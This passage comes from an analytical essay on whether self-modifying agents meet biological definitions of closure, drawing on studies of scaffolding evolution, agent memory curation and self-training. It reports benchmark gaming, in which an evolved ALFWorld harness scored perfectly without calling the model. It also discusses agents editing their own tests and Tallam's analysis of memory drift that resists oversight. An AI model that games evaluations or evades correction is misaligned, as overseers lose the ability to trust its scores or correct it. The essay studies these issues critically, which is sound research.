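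The fourth row matters most for closure because it tests whether an agent's current scaffolding helps to make the next version. When the original agent made every change, the score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents make the changes added another 11 points and raised the share of child agents that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%. This is decent evidence that later scaffolding depends on earlier scaffolding. However, the comparison does not hold spending equal, since the version without self-modification cost only about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues also repeated runs to check stability only for the full system on Polyglot.

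Removing the archive did more damage than removing self-modification. Without the archive, the system gained only three points on SWE-bench, because one bad change made every later change harder. The archive contributed most to keeping the lineage going, but the agents did not make it. Both the archive and the rule for choosing parents belong to the outer program, which the agents cannot edit.

### What later agents can and cannot change

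Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) had reported a similar result a month earlier in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. Their agent edited its own code and improved from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. The two papers used different subsets, so their final scores can't be used to tell which method is better. Zhang and colleagues approximated this rival method in the third row of their table, where it scored about ten points lower than their own. However, they tested the rival's selection rule inside their own system, which may not have suited it.

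Later work has loosened some of the restrictions. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent good at coding will also be good at producing better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine drops this assumption. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, combines the agent that does the tasks with the agent that modifies it, so the system can also edit its method of modification. Live-SWE-agent starts with only a shell and writes new tools for itself during a task.

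Newer systems score higher. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists 75.4% on SWE-bench Verified for Live-SWE-agent and 71.0% for GEA, in which a group of agents shares its experience. But Live-SWE-agent started at 70.6%, 20 points above the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score, so most of the difference between those two systems must come from something other than self-modification, probably better model weights.

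Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, distinguish what a system updates from how it proposes an update and how it admits one. An agent can have complete freedom to change its code and to suggest changes while someone else decides which changes survive. The following systems mostly work that way:

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer, as Xie describes it | The improver program | Weights, scoring function |
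| Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues | The agent's Python code, including prompts, tools and workflow | Weights, benchmarks, archive and parent selection, sandbox and time limits |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Robeyns and colleagues | The agent's own code | Weights, benchmark tasks |

Three systems differ slightly in which parts of an agent's scaffolding they let it change. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model that does the tasks also proposes changes to its instructions, tools and memory, while its weights and the evaluator stay fixed. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) limits the changes to four kinds of file and fixes the starting version, budget and selection procedure to make results comparable across models. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) allows the most change, letting the agent edit all the source code that runs it, but a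 fixed interface still calls the model, executes its commands and records what happens.

An agent that could edit its own tests could get a perfect score by deleting them, so there is good reason to keep the evaluator out of its reach. But then both the standard for good scaffolding and the decision to keep a particular version come from outside the agent.

### Whether the gains are real

A useful change should make the agent better at the tasks people will bring to it. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) makes this a formal condition for adopting a change, which must raise expected reward over users' tasks. Researchers can only estimate that improvement from a limited set of tasks, and scores on those tasks can rise without the agent getting better at users' tasks overall.

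Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to separate the reasons. They compared each evolved harness (another word for scaffolding) with two controls. One was the original harness with as much computing per task as the evolved one used. The other was the evolved harness after they had disabled any shortcuts that exploited quirks of the benchmark. If S is the score, the total gain is the sum of three parts:

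- overfitting = S(evolved) − S(evolved without shortcuts)
- extra computing = S(original with more computing) − S(original)
- remainder = S(evolved without shortcuts) − S(original with more computing)

They applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and method, and 21 showed a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for at least 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. Some shortcuts may have gone undetected, so real improvement accounted for at most the remaining 32%.

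The most extreme case came from ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the harness for a very small Qwen model, expanding the code from 66 lines to 503. The new harness reached a perfect score on the tasks used for the search without ever calling the model, using fixed recipes and a table of where each kind of object was likely to be.

The results were better on programming tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, one Qwen model gained 33.3 points, and 94% of that gain remained after the subtractions. In two other SWE-bench settings the whole gain remained, but the evolved harness did worse than the original on tasks held back from the search. Only one of the three methods that Ding and colleagues tested used the same model to edit the harness and run in it. With Opus 4.8 in both roles, this method gained nothing on SWE-bench. It gained 48.6 points on a mathematics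 benchmark, but all of that came from overfitting.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evolving an agent's harness works better than using the same amount of computing to retry the task. It compared several methods, each limited to five rounds, using three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Without access to the tests, the original harness averaged 68.2%, evolving the harness averaged 67.4%, and making five attempts and letting the model choose among them averaged 72.3%. For GPT-5.4, evolution lowered the score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

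With access to the tests, five attempts per task solved 82.0% of tasks and the evolved harness solved 69.7%. The first figure counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passes, while the second counts only one attempt. When both get five attempts, the scores are 82.0% and 79.0%. Unlike repeated attempts, an evolved harness can be reused on new tasks without running the search again. This helps only if the harness works on those tasks, and Wang and colleagues found limited generalization. They did find a large benefit in long games, including an 80% relative improvement on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out unfamiliar rules and gets frequent feedback.

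The Darwin Gödel Machine is open to some of these criticisms. It selected agents by their scores on the same benchmark it reported, and *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the machine's 50-task SWE-bench set comes from only two projects, Django and Sphinx. Zhang and colleagues inspected the code and found no memorized answers. They also tested the finished agents on other benchmarks and with other models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, which is hard to explain by overfitting to SWE-bench. Other transfers were weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot with one model gained barely a point on Polyglot when run with either of two other models.

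These doubts matter less for closure than for claims about accelerating progress, because closure requires production and upkeep rather than improvement. A cell does not have to make better enzymes each time, and an agent that kept replacing its scaffolding with something equally good would still be producing a part of itself. Benchmarks of improvement rarely measure upkeep.

### Improvement and repair

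Repair restores something that has stopped working, whereas improvement makes a working system better. Xie defines self-maintenance as a machine using its own means of construction to restore a target that was fixed before the repair began. In self-evolution, Xie's term for the second process, a selected change enters the machine's description of itself and passes to its descendants. A single change can do both, as when a machine replaces a lost part with one of a new design.

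The Darwin Gödel Machine does not repair itself in this sense. Nearly half of its new agents could not edit code, and the outer program discarded them. A finished agent also does not need to keep modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues connected the best SWE-bench agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it solved 59.5% of the tasks with no further changes to its code. That code could stay the same for years, as an idle agent's files can.

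Papers often use "repair" to mean something other than an agent restoring itself. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) defines harness repair as changing the scaffolding to correct diagnosed flaws. Those flaws may have been there from the start, so fixing them is closer to improvement. *SelfHeal* (2026) does start with broken code, but a separate agent writes the fix and another criticizes it, so the broken agent does not repair itself. After three rejected attempts, the system returns the last one anyway.

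*Wactorz* (2026) comes closer to routine maintenance. In this system, a language model writes the code for small agents, and the designers expect that code to contain faults. If an agent keeps producing errors, the system sends its code and the error report back to the model. The model repairs the code in place, and the system saves the new version. A supervisor restarts any agent that crashes. If the crashes continue, it waits longer between restarts, up to an hour, on the assumption that whatever the agent depends on will usually become available again. If code fails to compile, the system sends it to the user instead.

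If this process stopped, the supervisor would keep restarting agents with the same faulty code, so the system depends on its own repairs, at least until a person steps in. The process covers the agents that the model wrote, but not the supervisor that carries it out. In principle, an agent could maintain the supervisor too. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) includes the code for running tests and directing repairs among the parts of a harness that an agent can edit.

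Scaffolding maintained this way also has something like precariousness. Working code can fail because its surroundings change, even though its text does not wear out as a cell's parts do. For example, a company may withdraw a model or change its request format. Wactorz would detect such a change as a series of errors and prompt the model for a repair, which might work if the error report contained enough information about the new format.

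### Dalek

In Xie's Dalek, repair and reproduction are part of the agent's design, which is based on the self-reproducing automaton that the mathematician John von Neumann presented in 1948. Von Neumann's machine contains a constructor, a copier, a controller and a written description of the whole machine. The constructor reads the description and builds a new machine. The copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, and the controller puts the copy into the new machine and starts that machine. The machine can also carry a payload, a part that has no role in construction.

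Xie puts a language model in the payload's place, together with a program that tests the code the model writes. The model can change the machine only through the constructor, which installs new parts on request. A registry then adds each new part to the machine's description, and a permanent log records every change. When a Dalek reproduces, its offspring gets the description but starts with an empty log.

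In one experiment, Xie asked a Dalek that had no part for handling files to write a word into a file and read it back. The model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, wrote the missing part. Its first two versions failed the test and the third passed. The constructor then installed the part, and the machine used it to finish the task. The whole process took about 90 seconds, and the machine's offspring inherited the part. In an earlier attempt, the model had written code for that single task and never used the part it installed. Xie got the successful result by changing the model's instructions.

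Xie also damaged the machines to see what they could restore:

| Damage | Repair | What came from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Xie deleted the log of one group of parts | After a restart, the constructor compared the machine with its description and rebuilt the group | The restart; no live language model took part |
| A faulty request stopped one machine from restarting a dead neighbour | The model rewrote the part in about 70 seconds, and the neighbour restarted | The diagnosis and the old code |
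| Xie removed the controller, which handles reproduction | The model wrote a new one, and both the machine and its offspring reproduced with it; the whole run took four minutes | A specification of what the controller must do |

The last case is the most impressive. Without its controller, the machine did not respond to a request to reproduce. The model did not get the old code back and wrote a replacement with a different structure, so this was more than restoring a backup. But the machine did not detect the missing part or initiate its replacement. Xie states that the goals, specifications and diagnoses came from outside, and that each experiment with a live model ran only once. The experiments show that such repairs can happen, but not how often they would succeed.

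The machine cannot repair every kind of damage to itself. Every change has to pass through one part of the constructor, so if that part fails without a successor, the machine cannot install a replacement. A message that crashes the machine can also crash it again after each restart, because the machine tries to process the same message. A stopped Dalek cannot start itself, although another Dalek can start it.

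Xie calls Dalek a "closed machine", meaning that everything relevant to its claimed properties is either inside the machine or on a short list of things the host must do: run programs, store files and send messages. This is different from organizational closure. Xie takes the construction from von Neumann and mentions autopoiesis only as related work. A Dalek can pass a modified runtime (the program that delivers messages and runs the parts) to its offspring, although Xie wrote the modification used in the experiment.

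### Which parts depend on which

In all these systems, the model weights and the host help make the scaffolding. So does the evaluator, if choosing between versions counts as part of making them. None of the systems makes or repairs any of these in return, so they are external constraints in Montévil and Mossio's terms. Ding and colleagues' household controller needed no weights to do its tasks, because it did them without calling a model. But Opus 4.8 had written the controller, which could not rewrite itself without a model to call.

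Within the scaffolding, the dependence is less one-sided. The control loop runs the editing tool, and the editing tool writes the next version's control loop. This dependence is circular if we follow kinds of part across versions, as we do with ribosomes in a dividing cell. The versions themselves form a chain, because a new version does not help make its parent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed modifier supports this kind of dependence for the scaffolding as a whole, but does not isolate individual parts.

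Dalek has a clearer circle. Its constructor installs the part that runs the language model, and that part wrote a new controller when the old one was gone. The new controller then started an offspring, in which the constructor installed another copy of the part that runs the model. If the weights and the host count as background, these parts probably meet the definition of closure. But the two scripts that reinstall each other also met it, and Dalek's parts are hardly more precarious than those scripts, since Dalek's files would have lasted if Xie had left them alone.

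For a larger circle of dependence, the model's weights would also have to depend on the scaffolding. Zhang and colleagues expect that agents could eventually rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but they left this to future work because training takes so much compute.

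## Agents that curate their own memory

Training a new model is expensive, but an agent can write a note to itself for almost nothing, and its notes influence the ones it writes in later sessions. If Mₜ is the memory before session t, xₜ is whatever arrives from outside during the session, S is the scaffolding and W is the weights, then

Mₜ₊₁ = F(Mₜ, xₜ, S, W).

Nothing in this loop changes S or W. The memory is part of a closed organization only if old notes make a real difference to new ones and some other part of the agent depends on the notes. There is now good evidence that old notes affect new ones, but much less that anything else in the agent depends on the notes.

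### Adding, merging and deleting

In 2023 Charles Packer and colleagues presented MemGPT, which they compared to an operating system moving data between a computer's small working memory and its large disk. In MemGPT, the language model moves its own notes in a similar way. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) classes it among the systems in which the agent decides what to revise, merge or prune. Other systems leave some of these decisions to fixed rules. MemoryOS, for example, moves a note to long-term storage if the agent has used it often and recently.

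Most current systems use a similar small set of operations. Mem0, whose instructions to the model appear in *ElasticMem* (2026), has the model compare each new fact with the stored ones and choose whether to add it, update an old entry, delete one or change nothing. AgeMem, the system in *Agentic Memory* (2026), gives the agent tools for adding, updating and deleting notes, so it can edit memory as it would take any other action. Three more tools let it retrieve notes into the current session, summarize part of the session and filter out irrelevant messages.

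*MEMOIR* (2026) describes a fuller cycle, which leaves the model's weights alone:

1. The program ranks the notes by their relevance to a question, plus a bonus, and passes the top few to the model.
2. After the model answers, the program estimates how much each note contributed and updates that note's importance.
3. It links notes that contributed to the same answer, and stores the new exchange.
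4. During periodic "sleep", it looks for clusters of notes to merge. It replaces a cluster only if the merged note passes two quality checks and is short enough compared with the originals.

A merged note takes the highest importance of the notes it replaces. A separate operation retires outdated facts, which the program can restore, and another adds a summary of a session without deleting the source material. If the program can't read the model's answer on a proposed merge, it rejects the merge. Other projects also link memories, including OpenLife, whose agents store theirs in a graph.

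### OpenClaw's files

OpenClaw keeps an agent's identity and memory files in a folder called the workspace, and OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists what each file is for:

| File | Contents | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use memory | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| USER.md | The user's preferences and current projects | Every session, if it exists |
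| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts, decisions and short summaries | Private sessions with the user, if it exists |
| Daily logs | Detailed notes, one file per day | The documentation recommends reading today's and yesterday's |

OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md contains the line "This file is yours to evolve" and a request that the agent tell the user about any change to it. The agent can therefore edit both its record of events and the instructions for keeping that record.

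OpenClaw wakes its agents with a heartbeat timer. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a version in which the checklist was an optional file called HEARTBEAT.md. According to *Heartbeat migration*, the timer is now an ordinary scheduled job that the set-up routine creates once, and the checklist has moved into a private note attached to that job. The agent can update the note during a run, and the user can edit or delete the whole job.

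OpenClaw also reorganizes its long-term memory every night, by default at three in the morning. This feature, called dreaming, was originally optional, but OpenClaw's *Dreaming* lists it as on by default. The program first gathers recent material and looks for recurring themes. It then scores each candidate for long-term memory. How well the entry matched past searches counts for 30% of the basic score, how often it came up for 24%, and how recent it is and how many different searches found it for 15% each. The rest depends on how much it recurred over several days and how rich it is in concepts. Candidates that score high enough go to the model, which decides whether to add each one, merge it with an existing entry or let it supersede one. The model returns only these decisions, and the program writes the changes to memory.

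Nearly half of the score therefore depends on how earlier searches retrieved an entry, so using a memory helps to preserve it. But the developers deliberately weakened this loop in other places. Before learning from a transcript, the program removes any text that the agent had recalled from memory, so that an old note cannot be counted as new evidence for itself. The program also learns only from conversations and ignores scheduled runs, in which no person is present, although the agent can still record those runs by writing to its files directly. The program rejects any rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of the existing entries, and it saves the old version before each change.

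### An agent that chooses its own tasks

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, studied a simple version of the loop when nobody gives the agent a task. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, tools to list, read and write files in the folder that held the agent's own program. At the start of each run, the agent read its memory file and proposed a task. It worked on the task by planning, running code and looking at the result, then stored a summary. Only what the agent had written to files carried over to the next run.

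The agent could solve the tasks it set itself, but it often set the same ones again. It sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result but not the task, and then proposed the same task in the next run. Over many unsupervised runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognizing square numbers. Its tasks varied most when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, action and outcome together. When a user asked for more novelty, the agent complied in the next run, but it did not record the request and soon lost it.

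These results show that a note, or a missing one, can directly determine what an agent does next. They also show how much the weights contribute, since square-number checkers are common in programming exercises and the agent's memory gave it no reason to prefer them. The agent also did not recognize its own source code. It could answer questions about "the agent" in the files but failed when the same questions were about itself. Nachkov and colleagues report observations rather than success rates, and much stronger models have since appeared, so other agents may not fail in the same ways.

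### What repeated rewriting does to memory

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agents often replace old material with a summary. *KVMem* (2026) explains why this must sometimes fail. If two histories differ in one detail but produce the same summary, a model given only the summary cannot recover the difference. Whoever writes the summary has to guess which details later questions will depend on. According to *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026), OpenClaw users have noticed this problem when an agent works well for a whole session and then suddenly lacks critical information after the program condenses the conversation.

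*MemAgent* (2025) describes one such failure. The agent had to find where a certain software engineer's former employer had its headquarters, reading a long text in pieces while keeping a short memory. By turn 60 the memory was full of irrelevant material. At turn 289 the agent found the relevant passage but added the information to the end of the memory, where the length limit cut it off. It later condensed its notes and had room for the second clue, but it had already lost the first and gave a wrong answer.

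One omission of this kind might not matter much, but repeated rewriting can do more damage because each version is based on the last. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "summarization drift", which leaves the agent with a generic version of its history that fails on unusual cases.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The test started with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without any memory. The model then wrote lessons from these puzzles into a memory, with access to the correct solutions. When it updated the memory after every puzzle, its accuracy on the same 19 fell from 100% to 52.6% by the tenth round. When it wrote lessons from all the puzzles in a single update, accuracy stayed at 100%, even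 after 50 rounds.

The first figure may exaggerate the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved. They also ran a larger test ten times, on 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory at least once in ten attempts. Average accuracy still fell by 20 points, from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. Prompt length does not explain the fall, because padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) changed accuracy by less than four points.

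To find the cause, Dylan Zhang and colleagues ran the same stream of puzzles with different limits on how the model could update its memory:

| How the model updates memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites old notes | 43.2% |
| Adds notes and can see the old ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes, but does not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Adds notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

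The comparison between the second and fourth rows is the most useful for closure. In both, the model could only add notes, but it scored 20 points lower when it could see its earlier notes while writing. This is direct evidence that old memory helps determine the content of new memory. Here the influence was harmful, because early mistakes became part of the context for later lessons and spread.

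A single bad entry can noticeably harm an agent's performance. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, one stored procedure led an agent to keep clicking to the next page instead of buying the product, and its success rate rose when the researchers removed that procedure. With the same kind of memory, the success rate fell from 64% with 8 stored examples to 20% with 128, no better than with no memory.

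An obvious response is that a better agent would manage its memory more sensibly. The researchers tested this by giving a general-purpose coding agent full freedom to inspect, revise and delete its notes over 400 steps:

| Model | No memory | Best point | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

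Every model benefited at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 still ended up doing better than it would have without memory, but two of the others ended up doing worse. In a separate experiment, the researchers let the model choose between keeping raw records and turning them into lessons. It mostly kept the records and generally did better than when they required it to write lessons. So agents can avoid much of the damage by keeping their records unchanged, although records that grow without limit will eventually exceed what a model can read.

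Accurate notes can also mislead when the program retrieves them at the wrong moment. *RaMem* (2026) examined notes that were related to the question but came from an incompatible episode. An existing system, SimpleMem, ranked such a note first in 44% to 54% of examples, depending on the model.

### Layered Mutability

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) asks what these loops mean for the people who have to supervise an agent. The work grew out of an agent called Aineko, which can edit its own character files and keeps several levels of memory. Tallam divides such an agent into five layers that can change: the weights from initial training, the later training that shapes the model's default behaviour, the agent's description of itself, its memory, and any changes to the weights caused by the agent's own behaviour. Tallam leaves out hosts and power because the concern is how an agent's behaviour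 changes, not what keeps it running.

Tallam gives each layer a score between 0 and 1 for how fast it changes (μ), how easily people can observe it (o), how easily they can reverse a change (r) and how strongly it affects the rest (c). The difficulty of governing the layer is then

g = μc(1 − r)/(o + 0.05),

where the 0.05 prevents division by zero. Tallam chose the following values for illustration and did not measure them:

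| Layer | μ | c | r | o | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Changes to weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The self-description changes fastest but is easy to govern, because anyone can read the file and restore an old version. Memory is harder to govern, because a supervisor can read every note and still not know how much each one will affect the agent's decisions. Tallam also predicts a "ratchet", in which restoring an agent's original self-description will not restore its original behaviour if it built up memories while the description was altered.

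An experiment with GPT-4.1 mini tested this prediction. The original self-description asked for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the altered one asked for short, decisive answers with few caveats. While the altered version was in place, the agent received several messages from a user who wanted speed, and it decided whether to store them. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory. GPT-4.1 rated the answers to five workplace problems, such as whether to install a security patch that might break a customer's system. On a scale from 1 to 7, decisiveness was 2.0 in the original agent, 7.0 in the altered one with memory and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that survived was therefore

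(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The agent may have been following requests in its stored messages, which is a simpler explanation than drift in its identity. The messages asked for quick answers, and one asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. An agent with the original description might reasonably follow those requests. The experiment had no control group with the same messages and an unchanged description, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

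Tallam followed this with a pilot on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and 240 responses. The pilot replaced the judge with a numerical measure of difference in meaning. By this measure, the restored agents were on average about 80% as far from their original answers as the altered agents with memory had been. However, the agents had not written any of this memory, which consisted of 50 general technical questions and answers prepared in advance. Tallam acknowledges that adding almost any text to the prompt might change the answers, and that the pilot cannot show that memory caused the difference. Tallam also notes that the model keeps nothing between calls, so restoring the description and clearing the memory would give it exactly the same input as the original agent. This matters for closure because it would erase whatever had changed in the agent.

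### "Autopoietic closure"

Tallam calls the most serious threshold "autopoietic closure". An agent crosses it when its outputs become part of the data that reshapes its "future substrate", so that its behaviour and identity produce each other. The clearest example is an agent that trains on its own outputs. It is less clear whether an agent that only edits memory files qualifies, since Tallam generally uses "substrate" to mean the weights.

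The biological idea is stricter than Tallam's in one respect, because the parts of an autopoietic system must produce one another, whereas Tallam requires only that outputs influence what comes later. An agent that trained on its own text would meet Tallam's condition even if a company supplied the computers, started the training and replaced every broken disk. Tallam does not ask whether any part would decay without the others, and cites no work on biological autopoiesis.

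It is looser because a biologically closed system can remain open to correction. A bacterium produces its own enzymes while constantly adjusting to its surroundings. Tallam worries that an agent will learn more and more from feedback it has selected itself and lose contact with anything that could correct it. That is a reasonable worry about self-training, but it concerns isolation from evidence rather than self-maintenance, and an agent could have either without the other.

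### Whether the memory loop is closed

A defender of closure can make a better case with OpenClaw's files than with Tallam's term. AGENTS.md includes instructions for keeping memory, so it helps determine what the agent writes in MEMORY.md. The lessons in MEMORY.md can lead the agent to revise AGENTS.md. Each file stays the same while the model reads it, and each helps produce a later version of the other. If the model, the host and the rest of the scaffolding count as background, the two files seem to meet Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure. The experiment with hidden notes supports the general mechanism, since old notes changed the value of new ones by 20 points.

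The weights are a problem for this case, though not a decisive one. A memory file has no effect until a model interprets it, and a different model may interpret the same sentence differently. DNA also needs ribosomes and other machinery to read it, but a cell uses its DNA to make more of that machinery, while no note in MEMORY.md helps to make the model that reads it. Montévil and Mossio allow a closed set to depend on constraints outside it, so the files could still form a small closed set, though it would exclude the model that writes them.

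A stronger objection is that the agent works without its memory. If someone deletes a required file, OpenClaw puts a "missing file" marker in the model's input and carries on. If someone deletes MEMORY.md, OpenClaw just leaves that file out. The set-up command can recreate the standard files. A cell that lost all its enzymes could neither carry on nor replace them. Some agents would even do better without their memory. By step 400, DeepSeek V4 Pro was solving 18% of puzzles with its memory, compared with 28% without any.

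The defender can reply, with some force, that the particular agent would be gone even if a working agent remained. A person with severe amnesia has lost something important, and a user might feel the same about an OpenClaw agent that had lost two years of notes. But the person's body keeps maintaining itself, so we can say that the same organism has lost its memory. What remains of the agent is a program and a model that never depended on the notes.

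The notes do not depend much on the agent either, since the files remain when it is idle. OpenClaw recommends keeping a copy of the workspace in an online repository, which the user can use to move the agent to another machine. People and ordinary backup software can therefore preserve its memory for years while the agent is switched off.

Stored notes can become outdated even when the files remain intact. A note about a user's employer becomes wrong when the user changes jobs, and somebody has to correct it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents that only added notes did worse than agents without memory once the facts had reversed. In a more extreme case, OpenClaw stopped reading its checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, after the developers changed how scheduled runs work, so an agent could have kept the file up to date without any effect. The developers, rather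 than an agent, wrote a repair command to copy old checklists into the new system.

So memory needs upkeep to stay useful, but the puzzle experiments weaken the comparison with a cell. The puzzles did not change, yet the agents' memories became worse because of how the agents updated them. Being able to delete notes improved results by 14 points over only adding them, but the best result came from raw records that the agent never edited. In a cell, leaving the parts alone would give the worse result, since enzymes eventually stop working if nothing replaces them.

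Stale notes also rarely threaten the agent's existence. An agent with an outdated address for its user gives worse answers but keeps running. If an agent had to pay for its own server and its notes held the only record of the account and due date, an uncorrected error could shut it down, so maintaining its memory would help keep it running. A standard OpenClaw agent doesn't depend on its notes in this way, because the program keeps its settings and login details outside the workspace and schedules its runs whether or not the notes are accurate.

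## Where the model weights come from

An agent's model weights determine what it writes whenever it revises its code or notes. The agent can delete a mistaken lesson or rewrite a faulty tool because both are text, whereas the weights are billions of numbers. Researchers have had some success locating the numbers behind single facts, but to change what a model can do, they generally have to train it.

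OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a simplified account of how a company makes weights. It builds a large computer and uses it to train a model to predict text from a very large collection. It then draws out particular abilities with further training and prompting. For a text of N tokens, the first stage of training reduces

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. On text held back from training, OpenAI measured this quantity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and its newest models score below 0.8. OpenAI could not tell in advance which abilities would appear at which value. So even the engineers do not design weights piece by piece, as they might design a program. They set up a process that produces them.

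An ordinary agent controls no part of the process that produces its weights, and most agents can reach the finished weights only by sending requests to a company. The weights are therefore an external constraint, as they were for the agents that rewrote their scaffolding. The collection of training text is also an external constraint, since training does not use it up.

### When a provider withdraws a model

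Model weights are as durable as an agent's other files, but an agent can lose access to them. In June 2026, about a week after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the model comparison company Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the model as the leader on one of its tests and noted that it was not currently available.

An agent that relied on a single model would stop working in this situation unless someone connected it to another. The Automaton would probably cope better, since it can call models from several companies. But it would still depend on others to make those models, and this dependence is substantial because the weights produce everything the agent writes.

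When a provider retires a model and offers a newer one, the provider is renewing the agent's most important part, and it decides when this happens and what the replacement is like. A cell usually replaces a worn enzyme with another of the same kind, but the agent gets a different model to read its old memory files. An agent that runs an open model on its own host avoids forced replacement, because the weights stay on the disk after the developer stops supporting the model. But then nobody renews the weights, and what the model learned in training slowly goes out of date.

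### A model that writes its own training material

An agent could in principle renew its weights by training itself. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) present SEAL, a system that does part of this. They compare it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam instead of rereading the lecture. Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. The material it had to learn came from SQuAD, a standard collection of short texts with questions and answers.

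SEAL first teaches the model to write useful notes:

1. The program gives the model a passage and asks it to list several implications of the content. The model writes five versions of the list. Each version is a "self-edit".
2. For each self-edit, the program trains a copy of the model on the list. It uses LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights fixed.
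3. It asks each copy questions about the passage, with the passage hidden, and compares the replies with the reference answers.
4. It keeps the self-edit that led to the greatest improvement, and trains the original model to write more like that.

If θ stands for the weights, C for the passage, SE for a self-edit and SFT for ordinary training on example text, the second step is

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE),

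and the last is

θₜ₊₁ = SFT(θₜ, the pairs of C and SE that the program kept).

The weights θ′ exist only for the program to test. From one round to the next, the model keeps only its skill at writing self-edits, which it then uses on new passages. The researchers ran two rounds of 50 passages each. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so testing a round's 250 self-edits one at a time would take two to three hours.

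Zweiger and colleagues compared SEAL with simpler ways of training the same model, first on one passage at a time and then on 200 passages together:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own implications, before SEAL's training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
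| The passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Rereading the passage barely helped, while rewriting it helped a lot. With 200 passages, though, most of the gain came from having the model write implications at all, and learning to write better ones added only 2.8 points. With one passage, notes by a different model (fourth row) worked nearly as well as the model's own, and Zweiger and colleagues point out that a separate "teacher" could write all the self-edits. This matters for closure because the method does not require a model to write the lessons it learns from.

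In a second experiment, a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had more control over its training on ARC grid puzzles. It chose how to vary the training examples, for instance by rotating or flipping the grids, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. After training on 11 puzzles, it wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones. Of these 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct solution, compared with eight (20%) before SEAL's training. The sample was small, and the researchers had picked puzzles that this model could solve with the best settings people had found, which scored 100%.

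### Forgetting, and what people still supply

An agent that renewed its own weights would have to do so repeatedly without losing what it already knew. Zweiger and colleagues tested this by updating a model on a series of passages, one at a time, and asking it about all the earlier passages after each update. Performance on the earlier passages declined gradually as the edits accumulated but did not collapse. The model had not been trained to retain earlier updates, so one trained to do so might perform better.

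SEAL is awkward to describe as self-maintenance because each update damages some of what earlier updates built, and SEAL has no process for repairing the damage. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that checks each edit for signs of forgetting, then accepts it, rejects it or scales it down. The gate resembles OpenClaw's memory safeguards, which can refuse a rewrite that deletes too much. In both systems, the developers chose the standard that a change has to meet.

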